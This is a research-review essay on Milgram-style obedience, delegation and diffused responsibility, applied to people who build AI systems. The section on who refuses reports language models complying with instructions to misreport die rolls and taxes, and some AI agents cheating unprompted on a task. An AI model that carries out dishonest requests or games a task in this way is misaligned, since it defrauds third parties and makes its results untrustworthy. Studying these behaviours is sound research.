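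A simpler explanation is that people dread confrontation. Milgram noticed that participants were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they refused to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that sorted his conditions by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, about 55% of people continued to the final shock in the conditions that required a clash, compared with about 11% in the others. The conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether anyone was giving orders, but the explanation fits the low obedience when the experimenter was out of the room.

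The dispute matters in practice because the right safeguard depends on why people obey. If obedient people feel like mere instruments, making each person answerable for a decision might restrain them. If they believe in the project, they may accept responsibility gladly and carry on, as might an engineer convinced that a fraud detector protects public money. If they fear making a scene, they need a way to object without one, such as the anonymous reports that Anthropic allows. All three motives were probably present in Milgram's laboratory, in different people or in the same person at different moments.

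### From the laboratory to an AI pipeline

As in the experiments, people in AI development usually work far from those a system affects, and designers and evaluators usually supply part of the harm while somebody else completes it. An expert's figure of "3% error" could also reassure the deployer of the benefits model in roughly the way that "no permanent tissue damage" reassured Milgram's participants.

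The victims are harder to compare. Milgram's learner was one man whom the participant had met, and he protested as the shocks grew stronger. The benefits model's designer has met none of the 2,940 honest claimants who will lose their payments, and nobody can name them before the launch. If distance from the victim weakens restraint, an AI pipeline could weaken it more than any of Milgram's experiments did. But no one in those experiments had to respond to a harm that existed only as a forecast, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

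Direct orders are less common in an office than in Milgram's laboratory. A manager is more likely to set a launch date than to insist that an evaluator take the next step. In that respect the evaluator is closer to the participants who chose their own shock level, nearly all of whom kept the shocks low. But Milgram's participants could quit, keep their money and never see the experimenter again, whereas an evaluator who refuses has to face the same manager afterwards and may lose a promotion or a job.

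Having more time could make people more or less likely to refuse. Milgram's participants had to decide within minutes, alone and under pressure. An AI team has months to check the facts, talk to colleagues and find out who else objects. That last point matters because Milgram's participants were much more likely to refuse after others had refused. But over those months people can also get used to a project and build careers on it. Milgram's shocks rose by only 15 volts at a time, so there was never an obvious place to stop. A team that lowers the benefits model's threshold a little each month would have the same difficulty.

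The victims' protests also come at a different time. Milgram's participants heard the pounding while they could still refuse to press the next switch. In the benefits case, the caseworker is the first to hear from the claimants, after the agency has stopped their payments.

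## Do people in a chain of command feel less responsible, and does that change what they do?

People who follow an order, or pass one on, say they feel much less responsible than people who choose for themselves. The experiments that measured this feeling have not shown that it makes people do more harm.

The obedience rates reported by Milgram and by Kilham and Mann don't measure what people felt. Much of the evidence about feelings comes from the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and a changing group of colleagues, so independent laboratories have checked less of it than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

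### Measuring a feeling

The simplest way to measure how responsible people feel is to ask them. After a series of decisions, participants mark a scale from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible". But people may answer to make themselves look good. Someone who has just hurt a stranger for money benefits from saying that the decision was not really theirs, and someone in charge knows that a decent person would accept responsibility.

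The other method measures the sense of agency without asking about it. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to give shorter estimates when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds and someone estimates 400, the binding is 100 milliseconds. Psychologists often treat weaker binding as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. The method's advantage is that participants do not know which estimate would make them look good.

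Critics doubt that binding has much to do with agency. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) reports a virtual-reality experiment that found the same amount of binding whether or not people had acted intentionally, when the timing and position of what they perceived were the same. Binding might then come simply from perceiving one event as the cause of another. According to the replication record in FORRT's *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) repeated the experiment in *Intentional binding* and found more binding when people acted. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that where researchers have found an effect of intention, it was rather small.

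Responsibility ratings and time estimates can also disagree. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), 25 people in a brain scanner gave another person painful shocks, either freely or under orders. Their average responsibility rating fell from 855 to 316 under orders, but their binding, which is measured from time estimates, stayed almost the same (73 and 74 milliseconds). People whose ratings fell further tended to lose more binding, but the correlation was modest (0.38). *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* also reports no overall difference in time estimates between free and ordered shocks among its 27 participants. Ratings are therefore the more direct evidence about felt responsibility, even though participants may be tempted to distort them.

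### People who carry out orders

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) used real shocks, so there was no doubt about whether participants believed in them. Pairs of female students took turns as "agent" and "victim", so both knew how the shocks felt. In one condition, the agent was free to press either a key that earned her a little money and shocked the victim or a key that did neither. In the other, the experimenter stood beside the agent and told her which key to press.

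In the experiment that included ratings, 20 agents rated their responsibility at 87% on average when they chose freely and 35% when they followed orders. The average was 18% when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on a key that harmed nobody. By their ratings, following an order felt closer to being moved by someone else than to making a choice. Time estimates also fit this pattern, rising from 366 milliseconds when agents chose freely to about 425 when they followed orders, whether or not the order was to give a shock.

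The agents may have been partly right to feel less responsible under orders, since they had less control. Caspar and colleagues asked them how often they would have disobeyed if they could have, which suggests refusing was not a recognised option. The experimenter also fixed the number of shocks under orders, so the experiment cannot show whether feeling less responsible changed what anyone did.

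In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reported asking participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the shocks among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. This fits poorly with his theory of the agentic state, because people who saw themselves as mere instruments should have assigned nearly all of it to the experimenter.

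Participants who had refused to continue gave themselves the largest share of responsibility, which fits the idea that feeling responsible helps people stop. But participants who had just gone to 450 volts had more reason to shift the blame than those who had stopped. They also assigned more responsibility to the learner, which looks like an excuse made afterwards. The shares had to add up to a fixed total, so assigning more to one person could by itself lower the ratings of the others.

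### People who give orders

If obeying an order makes someone feel less responsible, the person who gave the order might feel fully responsible, or neither of them might. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested this with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the first experiment, commanders gave spoken orders. In the second, they pressed a key that displayed the order on the agent's screen.

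| Role | Felt responsibility, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 83% |
| Agent under orders | 41% | 37% |
| Commander whose orders the agent must follow | 82% | 90% |
| Commander whose orders the agent may ignore | Not tested | 42% |

Commanders felt about as responsible as agents who chose freely. In the first experiment, the responsibility ratings of a commander and an obedient agent added up to 123%, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two roles. If offices work the same way, an executive who orders a launch will feel responsible for it, and the staff who carry out the order will feel much less responsible.

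The time estimates suggest that agents felt less agency under orders. In the first experiment, their estimates rose from 437 milliseconds when they were free to choose to 487 when they were following orders. Commanders' estimates were 477 when they gave orders and 475 when they merely watched, so giving the order did not seem to add to their sense of agency. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders reported feeling responsible because they knew they should. But binding may depend partly on moving one's own hand, and these commanders only spoke. In the second experiment, commanders pressed a key and their estimates still did not differ, but they were judging longer and less regular delays, which included the agent's reaction time.

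Across the two experiments, whether participants acted as commanders or free agents had no clear overall effect on the number of shocks. In the first experiment, participants ordered 31.6 shocks in 60 trials as commanders and gave 29.2 as free agents. In the second, they ordered 31.3 and gave 36.3. Both differences were statistically significant, but in opposite directions.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that the free agents gave more shocks in the second experiment because the victim could not tell who had made the decision, which let agents hide behind the commander. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, people behaved worse when the victim could not trace a shock to them, even though they still rated their responsibility at 83%. Pay also differed, because a commander's order to shock earned money for the agent as well as for herself, so some commanders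 may have ordered shocks out of generosity to the agent.

### People who pass orders on

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared giving orders with only relaying them. In the first experiment, 40 people worked in pairs, taking turns as the victim and as the participant in a brain scanner. The participant pressed a button marked "shock" or "no shock" to tell an agent whether to shock the victim. The agent always complied, and the participant watched the victim's hand on a video screen. Each shock earned the participant five cents.

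Every participant did 60 trials in each of three roles. In the two commanding roles, they decided freely and either a human or a robot carried out the order. In the third, they relayed the experimenter's orders to a human agent. A second experiment used the same roles with 48 other people, outside the scanner.

| Role | Felt responsibility, first experiment | Shocks in 60 trials | Felt responsibility, second experiment | Shocks in 60 trials |
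|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding a human | 81% | 24.3 | 76% | 22.5 |
| Commanding a robot | 82% | 24.1 | 86% | 22.6 |
| Relaying an order | 56% | 24.6 | 56% | 27.5 |

Relaying an order lowered felt responsibility by 20 to 30 percentage points. In the first experiment, commanders could order up to 60 shocks and chose about 24, or 41%. The experimenter told intermediaries to order only 30, and they relayed about 25, or 82%. Because intermediaries had half as many shocks to give, the nearly equal totals don't show that feeling less responsible had no effect on restraint.

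The same people played both roles, so their free choices suggest what they would have done without orders. At a rate of 41%, they would have ordered about 12 shocks in 30 trials.

| | 30 trials with an order to shock | 30 trials with an order not to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying orders | About 25 | Close to 0 | About 25 |
| Choosing freely | About 12 | About 12 | About 24 |

Orders to shock, given in half of the trials, roughly doubled the number of shocks, and orders not to shock prevented nearly all of them in the other half. The totals match only because the experimenter happened to split the orders evenly. If every order had been to shock and people had complied at the same rate, they would have relayed about 49 shocks.

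The second experiment has the same flaw, although its result looks more like weakened restraint. Intermediaries relayed about five more shocks than the same people ordered when they were free to choose, but they would have relayed fewer if they had received only 15 orders to shock.

Refusals are a better measure of moral restraint. In the first experiment, 12 of the 40 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials. Ten of them (a quarter of all participants) had refused to relay orders to shock, and the other two had disobeyed both kinds of order equally often. In the second experiment, 13 of the 48 participants disobeyed, and ten of them (about a fifth of all participants) refused to relay shocks. These results don't show whether relaying weakened restraint, because the researchers didn't give the same orders to people who pressed the shock button themselves.

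Caspar and colleagues also collected time estimates in the second experiment, with usable data from 28 participants. The estimates did not differ between commanding and relaying, despite the large gap in ratings. Perhaps both roles feel much the same in the moment, and intermediaries give lower ratings because they know the decision was not theirs. Or the time estimates may not be sensitive to the difference that the ratings measure. The experiment had no direct agents for comparison, so it also cannot show whether the sense of agency was equally strong or equally weak in the two roles.

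### What the brain scans add

Distance could weaken restraint by dulling people's response to a victim's pain. The scans give this idea little support, partly because only 23 of the 40 participants had usable scans. The researchers excluded 12 people who had delivered too few shocks to analyse, so the results omit many of the most restrained participants.

Brain regions that respond to the sight of pain were more active when the victim received a shock, but their activity did not differ significantly among the three roles. With 23 people, the scans had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was as large as about 0.9 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one.

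Caspar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that commanders and intermediaries respond less to a victim's pain than people who deliver the shock themselves. These direct agents came from an earlier study with a similar design, so any difference between the two samples could affect the result. Some brain regions were more active in the direct agents. On a more specific measure, a pattern of brain activity that other researchers had linked to seeing bodily pain, only one of six comparisons between the studies was significant. Direct agents who chose freely responded more strongly than intermediaries (p = .015), but this difference would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Those two groups differed in their freedom to choose as well as in their distance from the act.

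### Soldiers and officers

If following orders for a few minutes changes how people feel, years in a hierarchy might have a more lasting effect. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) first compared 38 Belgian officer cadets near the start of their training with 39 civilian students. The civilians' time estimates were longer under orders than when they chose freely. The cadets' estimates hardly differed, because they were already long when the cadets chose freely.

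A second comparison included privates and senior cadets with about five years of officer training. The privates resembled the new cadets, but the senior cadets resembled the civilians. Caspar and colleagues suggest that military life weakens the sense of agency and that training officers to answer for their decisions restores it.

This is a hopeful idea, but the study compared different people instead of following the same ones through training. Senior cadets had master's degrees, for example, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The new cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which is evidence against the explanation that cadets with a weak sense of agency drop out before they become seniors. The conclusion also relies on the disputed time estimates, and so few people disobeyed that the study could not test whether a stronger sense of agency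 helps soldiers refuse an order.

### Does feeling responsible hold people back?

None of these experiments shows that feeling less responsible causes people to do more harm. The most direct evidence is a correlation of −0.39 in the second 2022 experiment, where commanders who rated themselves more responsible had freely ordered fewer shocks. The ratings account for about 15% of the variation in shocks.

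But participants rated their responsibility after ordering the shocks, so those who had ordered many may have played it down. Personality could also produce the correlation. Across both 2022 experiments, people who scored higher on one scale of a psychopathy questionnaire ordered more shocks, and they may also feel less responsible for what they do.

Comparing commands to a robot with commands to a human is a better test of cause and effect. In the second experiment, people felt about 11 percentage points more responsible when they commanded a robot, although their freedom and pay were the same. If the correlation were causal, that increase should have prevented roughly three shocks in 60, judging by how widely ratings and shocks varied. The actual averages were 22.6 shocks with the robot and 22.5 with the human. A larger change in felt responsibility might still matter, especially among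 people who feel little to begin with.

There is good evidence that dividing work makes people who follow or relay orders feel less responsible, but much less evidence that it does so for people who give orders. It remains unproven that feeling less responsible weakens restraint. In the 2022 experiments, weaker restraint produced more harm by design, because the agent always complied and every refusal to relay a shock spared the victim one. In an AI pipeline, a refusal may not prevent harm.

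A proper test would give everyone the same orders, the same pay and the same power to refuse, make a randomly chosen group feel more responsible, and compare how often each group refuses.

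## Does handing the act to another person or a machine make wrongdoing easier?

People often behave more selfishly or dishonestly when another person or a machine carries out the act for them. They may feel less guilty, expect less blame, or find it easier to pick a dishonest option from a menu than to tell a lie.

Researchers decided who gave orders and who relayed them in the shock experiments, but in the experiments below, the person in charge usually chooses whether to delegate the act, and sometimes how clearly to say what they want. An AI company makes similar choices when it hires a contractor or sets a model's training goal.

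### Hiring a selfish agent

Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to share with a recipient who has no say. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either divided the money themselves or hired an agent to divide it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

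Participants could get a selfish split without asking for one by continuing to hire agents who shared little. This gave agents who wanted to be hired again a reason to share little.

One explanation is that the participant feels less responsible for the split, while the agent feels bound to carry out the participant's wishes. But competition between agents could produce the same result without any change in feelings, because participants would stop hiring generous agents. We can't tell from the amounts shared which of these happened.

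### Escaping blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting victims punish. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One member could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for themselves and a second member and 1 each for the other two. The first member could also leave the choice to the second. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

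If the delegate chose the unfair split, recipients mostly punished the delegate and hardly punished the person who had delegated. About 40% of delegates chose it. Before punishment, delegating therefore earned 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points on average, compared with 5 for choosing the fair split directly and 9 for choosing the unfair one. After punishment, delegating was the most profitable of the three, so punishment must have reduced the earnings of people who chose the unfair split directly by more than 2.4 points on average.

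People delegated three times as often when recipients could punish them, which is good evidence that many delegate to avoid blame. In other groups that played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and recipients did not learn to punish it more.

Some people still delegated when nobody could punish them, which is harder to interpret. Anyone who feared only punishment could now take the unfair split openly, so those who still delegated might have done so out of guilt or indecision.

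Blame can shift even when an intermediary has no real choice. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) found that onlookers punished people less for keeping money from a poorer player if the transaction went through an intermediary, even a completely passive one. In one case, a player could take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with the poorer player. Onlookers punished this less than keeping the $10 directly, although the poorer player got nothing either way.

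Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, gave an intermediary only two outcomes to choose from, both unfair. Players who acted through this intermediary received less punishment and earned more than those who chose an unfair outcome directly. The intermediary received more punishment than if the first player had decided alone, except when the intermediary's part was to start a random draw.

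These punishments are a poor guide to moral responsibility. An evaluator whose managers allow only a choice between two bad models cannot prevent harm, but the public may still blame the evaluator for the model they choose. An executive who understands this can shift blame by involving more people, whether or not doing so eases the executive's conscience.

Shifting blame does not always work. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be split. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. The researchers attribute this to the way the spokespeople delivered the news.

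Delegating to a machine may protect people from blame more than delegating to another person does. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid guilt by not finding out how their choice affects others, which is called wilful ignorance. The best-known test is a 2007 experiment by Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. Participants could either take $6 and leave $1 for another person, or take $5 and leave $5.

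In another version, participants saw only their own payments. The other person's payments might be the same as before or might be reversed, in which case taking $6 would hurt nobody. Participants could click a button to find out for free. Many chose not to, and people behaved significantly less generously than when they had the information from the start.

Someone who cared only about money would take the $6 either way, and someone who cared only about the other person would click to learn the facts. The people of interest would share if they knew the facts but prefer not to learn them. They seem to want to think of themselves as fair without giving up the money.

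Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind experiment. The design was meant to stop even the researchers from linking a choice to a person, so fear of their disapproval is unlikely to explain the result. Compared with the punishment experiments, this is better evidence that people want to avoid feeling guilty as well as being blamed.

A deployer who receives the benefits model's "3% error" figure and never asks how many flagged claimants are innocent is much like someone who doesn't press the button. Delegation makes it easier to stay ignorant, because people who hand over work don't see the details unless they ask.

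### Getting a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on delegating dishonesty to machines. In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

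Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a simple computer program, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to instruct it:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each of the ten rolls | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each number from 1 to 6 | About 75% |
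| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

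These percentages depend partly on the options people were given. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would be honest about 14% of the time, close to the actual figure. One of the three training sets was honest, so choosing at random would give 33%. A person who set the dial carelessly could inflate the reports but not lower them.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. If some people chose at random and the rest were as honest as those who wrote rules, about 99% would have had to set the dial at random to bring honesty down from 75% to 15%. The corresponding figure for the training sets is 60%. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the size of the reports, and when they relabelled the dial to refer only to profit.

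A more plausible version of this objection is that people picked a middle setting because it looked like a sensible compromise. If 80% did so and the rest were as honest as the rule-writers, 15% overall would be honest. But there is no sensible compromise between reporting a die roll correctly and making money from it. The dial made lying look like balancing two reasonable goals, which may be why people found it easy.

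### Deniability, vagueness or ease?

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they have deniability, meaning they can get a machine to lie without telling it to. In Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Nils Köbis says people are more willing to cheat "especially when they don't have to say it outright". The participants might also have cheated because they were unsure what the machine would do, or because it took so little effort.

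Real uncertainty about what the machine would do does not explain much. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. The instruction to "maximize profit" is also hardly ambiguous when only false reports can raise the profit.

Effort may matter more than deniability. People who report in person have to type a separate lie for each roll they inflate, while people who use the dial can inflate many rolls with one turn. This could also help explain why honesty fell to 75% among people who wrote rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. A rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" leaves no room for denial, but a person has to write it only once, however many 1s come up.

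A later experiment suggests that effort isn't the whole explanation. Participants gave instructions in their own words, so they could have asked for ten sixes in a short sentence. Judging by the results they said they had wanted, only about 25% asked for any cheating, similar to the rate among people who wrote rules and far below the rate among those who used the dial.

This result also fits poorly with the deniability explanation, because people can easily hint in ordinary language, yet most participants did not. According to Scientific American, one who did told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

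People may find it harder to write a hint than to select an option someone else has written. They may also take a dial marked "maximize profit" as a sign that the researchers consider profit an acceptable goal. However, the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because participants in the written-instruction experiment reported rolls themselves as well as instructing a human and a machine, and may have tried to be consistent.

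Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the dial and printing next to each setting how many false reports it would produce. If cheating fell sharply, deniability would be the likely reason people had cheated with the original dial. If people cheated just as much, effort or the apparent permission would be a more likely reason.

### Training data and goals

The two methods that produced the most cheating resemble how designers build AI systems. Designers choose examples for the model to learn from and a goal for it to pursue, and they rarely write rules for individual cases. The training process determines how the model handles those cases.

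The benefits model's designer might train it on the agency's past decisions and reward it for the amount of money it recovers. If caseworkers wrongly suspended many honest people, the model may learn to do the same. The designer never has to write "suspend people who have done nothing wrong", just as the participants never had to write "report a 6 when the die shows 1". The deployer's threshold is even more like the dial, since one small adjustment can affect thousands of people.

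The comparison is weaker in other ways. The participants knew exactly what an honest report was and kept the extra money. A designer often has to make a trade-off, such as between missing fraud and accusing the innocent, and may gain nothing personally from either choice. Designers and evaluators also test a model before release and can see what their choices have produced, so a designer who finds that most flagged claimants are innocent can no longer claim not to know.

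The experiments show that people may cheat more when a machine carries out the act. But each participant acted alone, so the experiments did not test whether dividing the choice of data, goal and threshold among three people would make this worse.

### Who refuses?

Handing an act to another person adds someone who can refuse. Köbis and colleagues tested this by giving the same written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. They later added the models GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. The people earned a bonus for reporting what the person instructing them wanted.

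People were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat on the die rolls than to ask humans, but the machines complied more often. When instructed to report all sixes, about half of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests and the other three models with 98%.

A further experiment used a task more like filing taxes. After earning some money, 695 people gave instructions for declaring it, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. However, when human and AI raters judged how dishonest the instructions were, their ratings did not differ significantly between instructions for humans and instructions for machines.

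When the person giving the instructions wanted to declare nothing, the agents responded as follows:

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| AI model | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Humans and models were equally likely to be completely honest. Humans were much more likely to cheat a little on the other person's behalf, while the models usually either cheated fully or not at all.

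About 10% of the instructions were to declare nothing. For every 1,000 instructions, human agents would therefore carry out about 27 complete evasions, and the models about 64. Delegating to the models instead of humans would more than double the number of complete evasions, even if people gave both the same instructions.

This qualifies the idea that dividing up an act weakens restraint. A human assistant may be an obstacle to wrongdoing, and replacing the assistant with an obedient machine removes that obstacle. People may also seek out dishonest machines. In another of the experiments, people who saw agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

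Instructions to the models reduced the problem but usually did not eliminate it. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models' behaviour on the die rolls. Explicitly forbidding misreporting at the end of the user's message worked best. To use this method, a company would have to foresee how people might cheat on each task and write a ban for it.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones vary widely in how often they cheat. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents had an opportunity to cheat on a task. Two Claude models never cheated, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini cheated in nearly every trial. The experiment tested what the agents did on their own, so it does not show how these models respond to a person who asks them to cheat.

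But a model that cheats without encouragement may create a worse problem. A manager who tells it to "get the best result you can" might get a dishonest result from an instruction nobody could object to, and might not know whether to feel guilty.

### Do people feel less responsible when a machine acts?

Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. Their results show that behaviour changed, but don't establish that a change in how responsible participants felt caused it.

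Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, come closer to testing this. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT make the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program did the same job. About 35% of participants chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment much longer, and those who did gave significantly less.

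Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the smaller gifts probably don't reflect ChatGPT mainly attracting selfish people. Those who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it, which fits the idea that people use a machine to make selfishness feel more acceptable. But some participants may have decided to give less first and then used ChatGPT to feel better about it, in which case involving ChatGPT did not cause the smaller gift.

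Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied a choice in which participants had nothing to gain personally. In two experiments totaling 5,639 people, participants could send $5 to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, or $7 to one that would give seven children vitamin A. They could also leave the choice to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant.

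In the first experiment, 17% of people delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a human. In the second, which used German and American samples chosen to resemble the general population, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a human. People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. Since people chose whether to delegate, those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

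Hüholt and Szech suggest that people persuade themselves that the AI is competent so that they can hand over the burden. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities only slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5).

The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest a more innocent explanation. More people delegated to the AI than to a human, but similar numbers did so to hand over responsibility. Out of about 400 people in each group, 13 gave that reason for choosing the AI (19% of those who delegated to it) and 12 gave it for choosing a human (44%). Another 30 people chose the AI because they thought it would make a better decision, while only one chose the human for that reason. The AI's extra popularity thus came mostly from confidence in its judgement, unless that confidence was itself an excuse.

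Neither charity was a wrong choice, so the charity experiments show that people were willing to hand over moral decisions, but not that they were willing to do harm. Machines also do not always make people feel less responsible. In one of the shock experiments, commanders felt more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave them to a human. This may be because the robot only carried out an explicit order, whereas the AI in the charity experiments made the decision itself.

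### A few cents and no victim in sight

Most participants in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues could gain only small sums. A person who lied about every die roll below six made only 25 cents more than an honest one. Larger rewards would increase the temptation, but serious harm to another person would give people a stronger reason to refuse. A designer who would turn a dial to earn a few extra cents might refuse if it meant that a family could not pay its rent.

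The researchers paid the extra money in the die-roll task, so there was no obvious victim. In the tax task, the Red Cross lost money. Participants said they strongly supported the charity, but they did not meet anyone the money would have helped. People who behave dishonestly in die-roll tasks are also more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school and deceive customers, but the 15% figure still may not apply in an office.

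No independent team seems to have published a direct replication yet. The two main experiments gave nearly identical results, but the same researchers ran both, using the same online recruitment service and the same menus.

The participants also knew that nobody would later ask them to justify their instructions. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a human. A manager's hint to a colleague that the figures should look better may leave no record, but a training goal of "maximize money recovered" stays in the project's files, where an investigator can find it and ask who chose it.

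## What happens among the people who build, test and release AI systems?

Many people who build AI systems acknowledge that their work can do harm but regard preventing that harm as somebody else's job. This fits the idea that dividing the work weakens moral restraint but doesn't establish it, because no study seems to have compared how AI practitioners act when they share a decision and when they make the same decision alone.

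Most of the direct evidence comes from interviews with people who have real managers, clients and launch dates, which the laboratory experiments lacked. But the interviews rely on people's own accounts of their conduct, and the participants in the seizure experiment were wrong about what had influenced them.

### Somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Programmers build large systems from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This makes software easier to build, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also teaches engineers to treat everything outside their own module, including the people it might harm, as outside their responsibility.

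One participant compared his work to making pipe-manufacturing equipment that a buyer then used to make gun barrels. Another, who had built a translation demo from existing components, thought the open-source project was responsible for the framework he had used and the client for whatever happened after deployment. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers kept him away from customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

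That remark resembles the choice not to press the button in the experiments on wilful ignorance. But the lead did not have to avoid the information himself, because the company's division of labour kept it from him. Widder and Nafus add that when engineers placed responsibility elsewhere, they seemed to be stating a fact rather than making an excuse.

Engineers closer to the final use had more control. The same technical lead said his company could choose its customers, which someone who publishes free software cannot do. But even people near the end of the pipeline said someone else was responsible.

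Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, found a similar pattern among 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. According to the practitioners, laws, employers and clients set the aims, practitioners turn those aims into software, and users and the software itself determine what happens next.

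They did not disown all responsibility, however. Clients rarely understood the technical work, so practitioners had to make decisions that nobody else could check. One participant said that clients say "what to do, not how to do it". Another described data scientists who are told to maximise profit but given no moral guidance. The company can then end up advertising on an extremist website that nobody wanted to support, because the site's readers click on the advertisements. The client resembles a participant in the dishonesty experiments who turned the dial to "maximize profit", except that a human designer carries out the instruction.

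The developers studied in *This is Just a Prototype*, who worked in startup-like settings, seem to have had a strong but narrow sense of responsibility. They felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They also had ethical concerns, but these did not affect how they worked.

Stephen Slota and colleagues interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy for *Many hands make many fingers to point* (2023). Participants said that spreading design, deployment and regulation across many parties makes it hard to hold anyone accountable and leaves users unable to challenge a system's results.

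Experts considering AI risks more broadly place more responsibility on the developers at the start of the chain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different parties were for addressing 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, the typical rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings concern responsibility for addressing a risk, not blame for a particular harm, so an engineer who blames the client could be right about a single case.

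### People who accept responsibility

Other practitioners in similar workplaces readily accept responsibility. In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) analysed interviews with 40 people who developed predictive models for American health care. The interviewers asked about harms, benefits and regulation, but not directly about responsibility, so participants had less reason to prepare a flattering answer.

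Some developers played down the harms or their own part in them. Nichol and colleagues sorted these statements into eight types, including claims that a doctor makes the final decision, that harm comes from misuse, that regulation will prevent harm, and that current medical practice is worse. Others said they would bear part of the blame for a harmful false alarm. One said that data scientists have great power over insurance claims because their colleagues don't understand the threshold. That developer preferred to set it so that more people would be paid.

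Almost nobody made both kinds of statement. All 40 participants worked in organisations that divide the work, so division alone cannot explain why only some distanced themselves. Differences in personality, training or position might explain it. In a later count by the same researchers, about 70% of participants had made at least one morally engaged statement.

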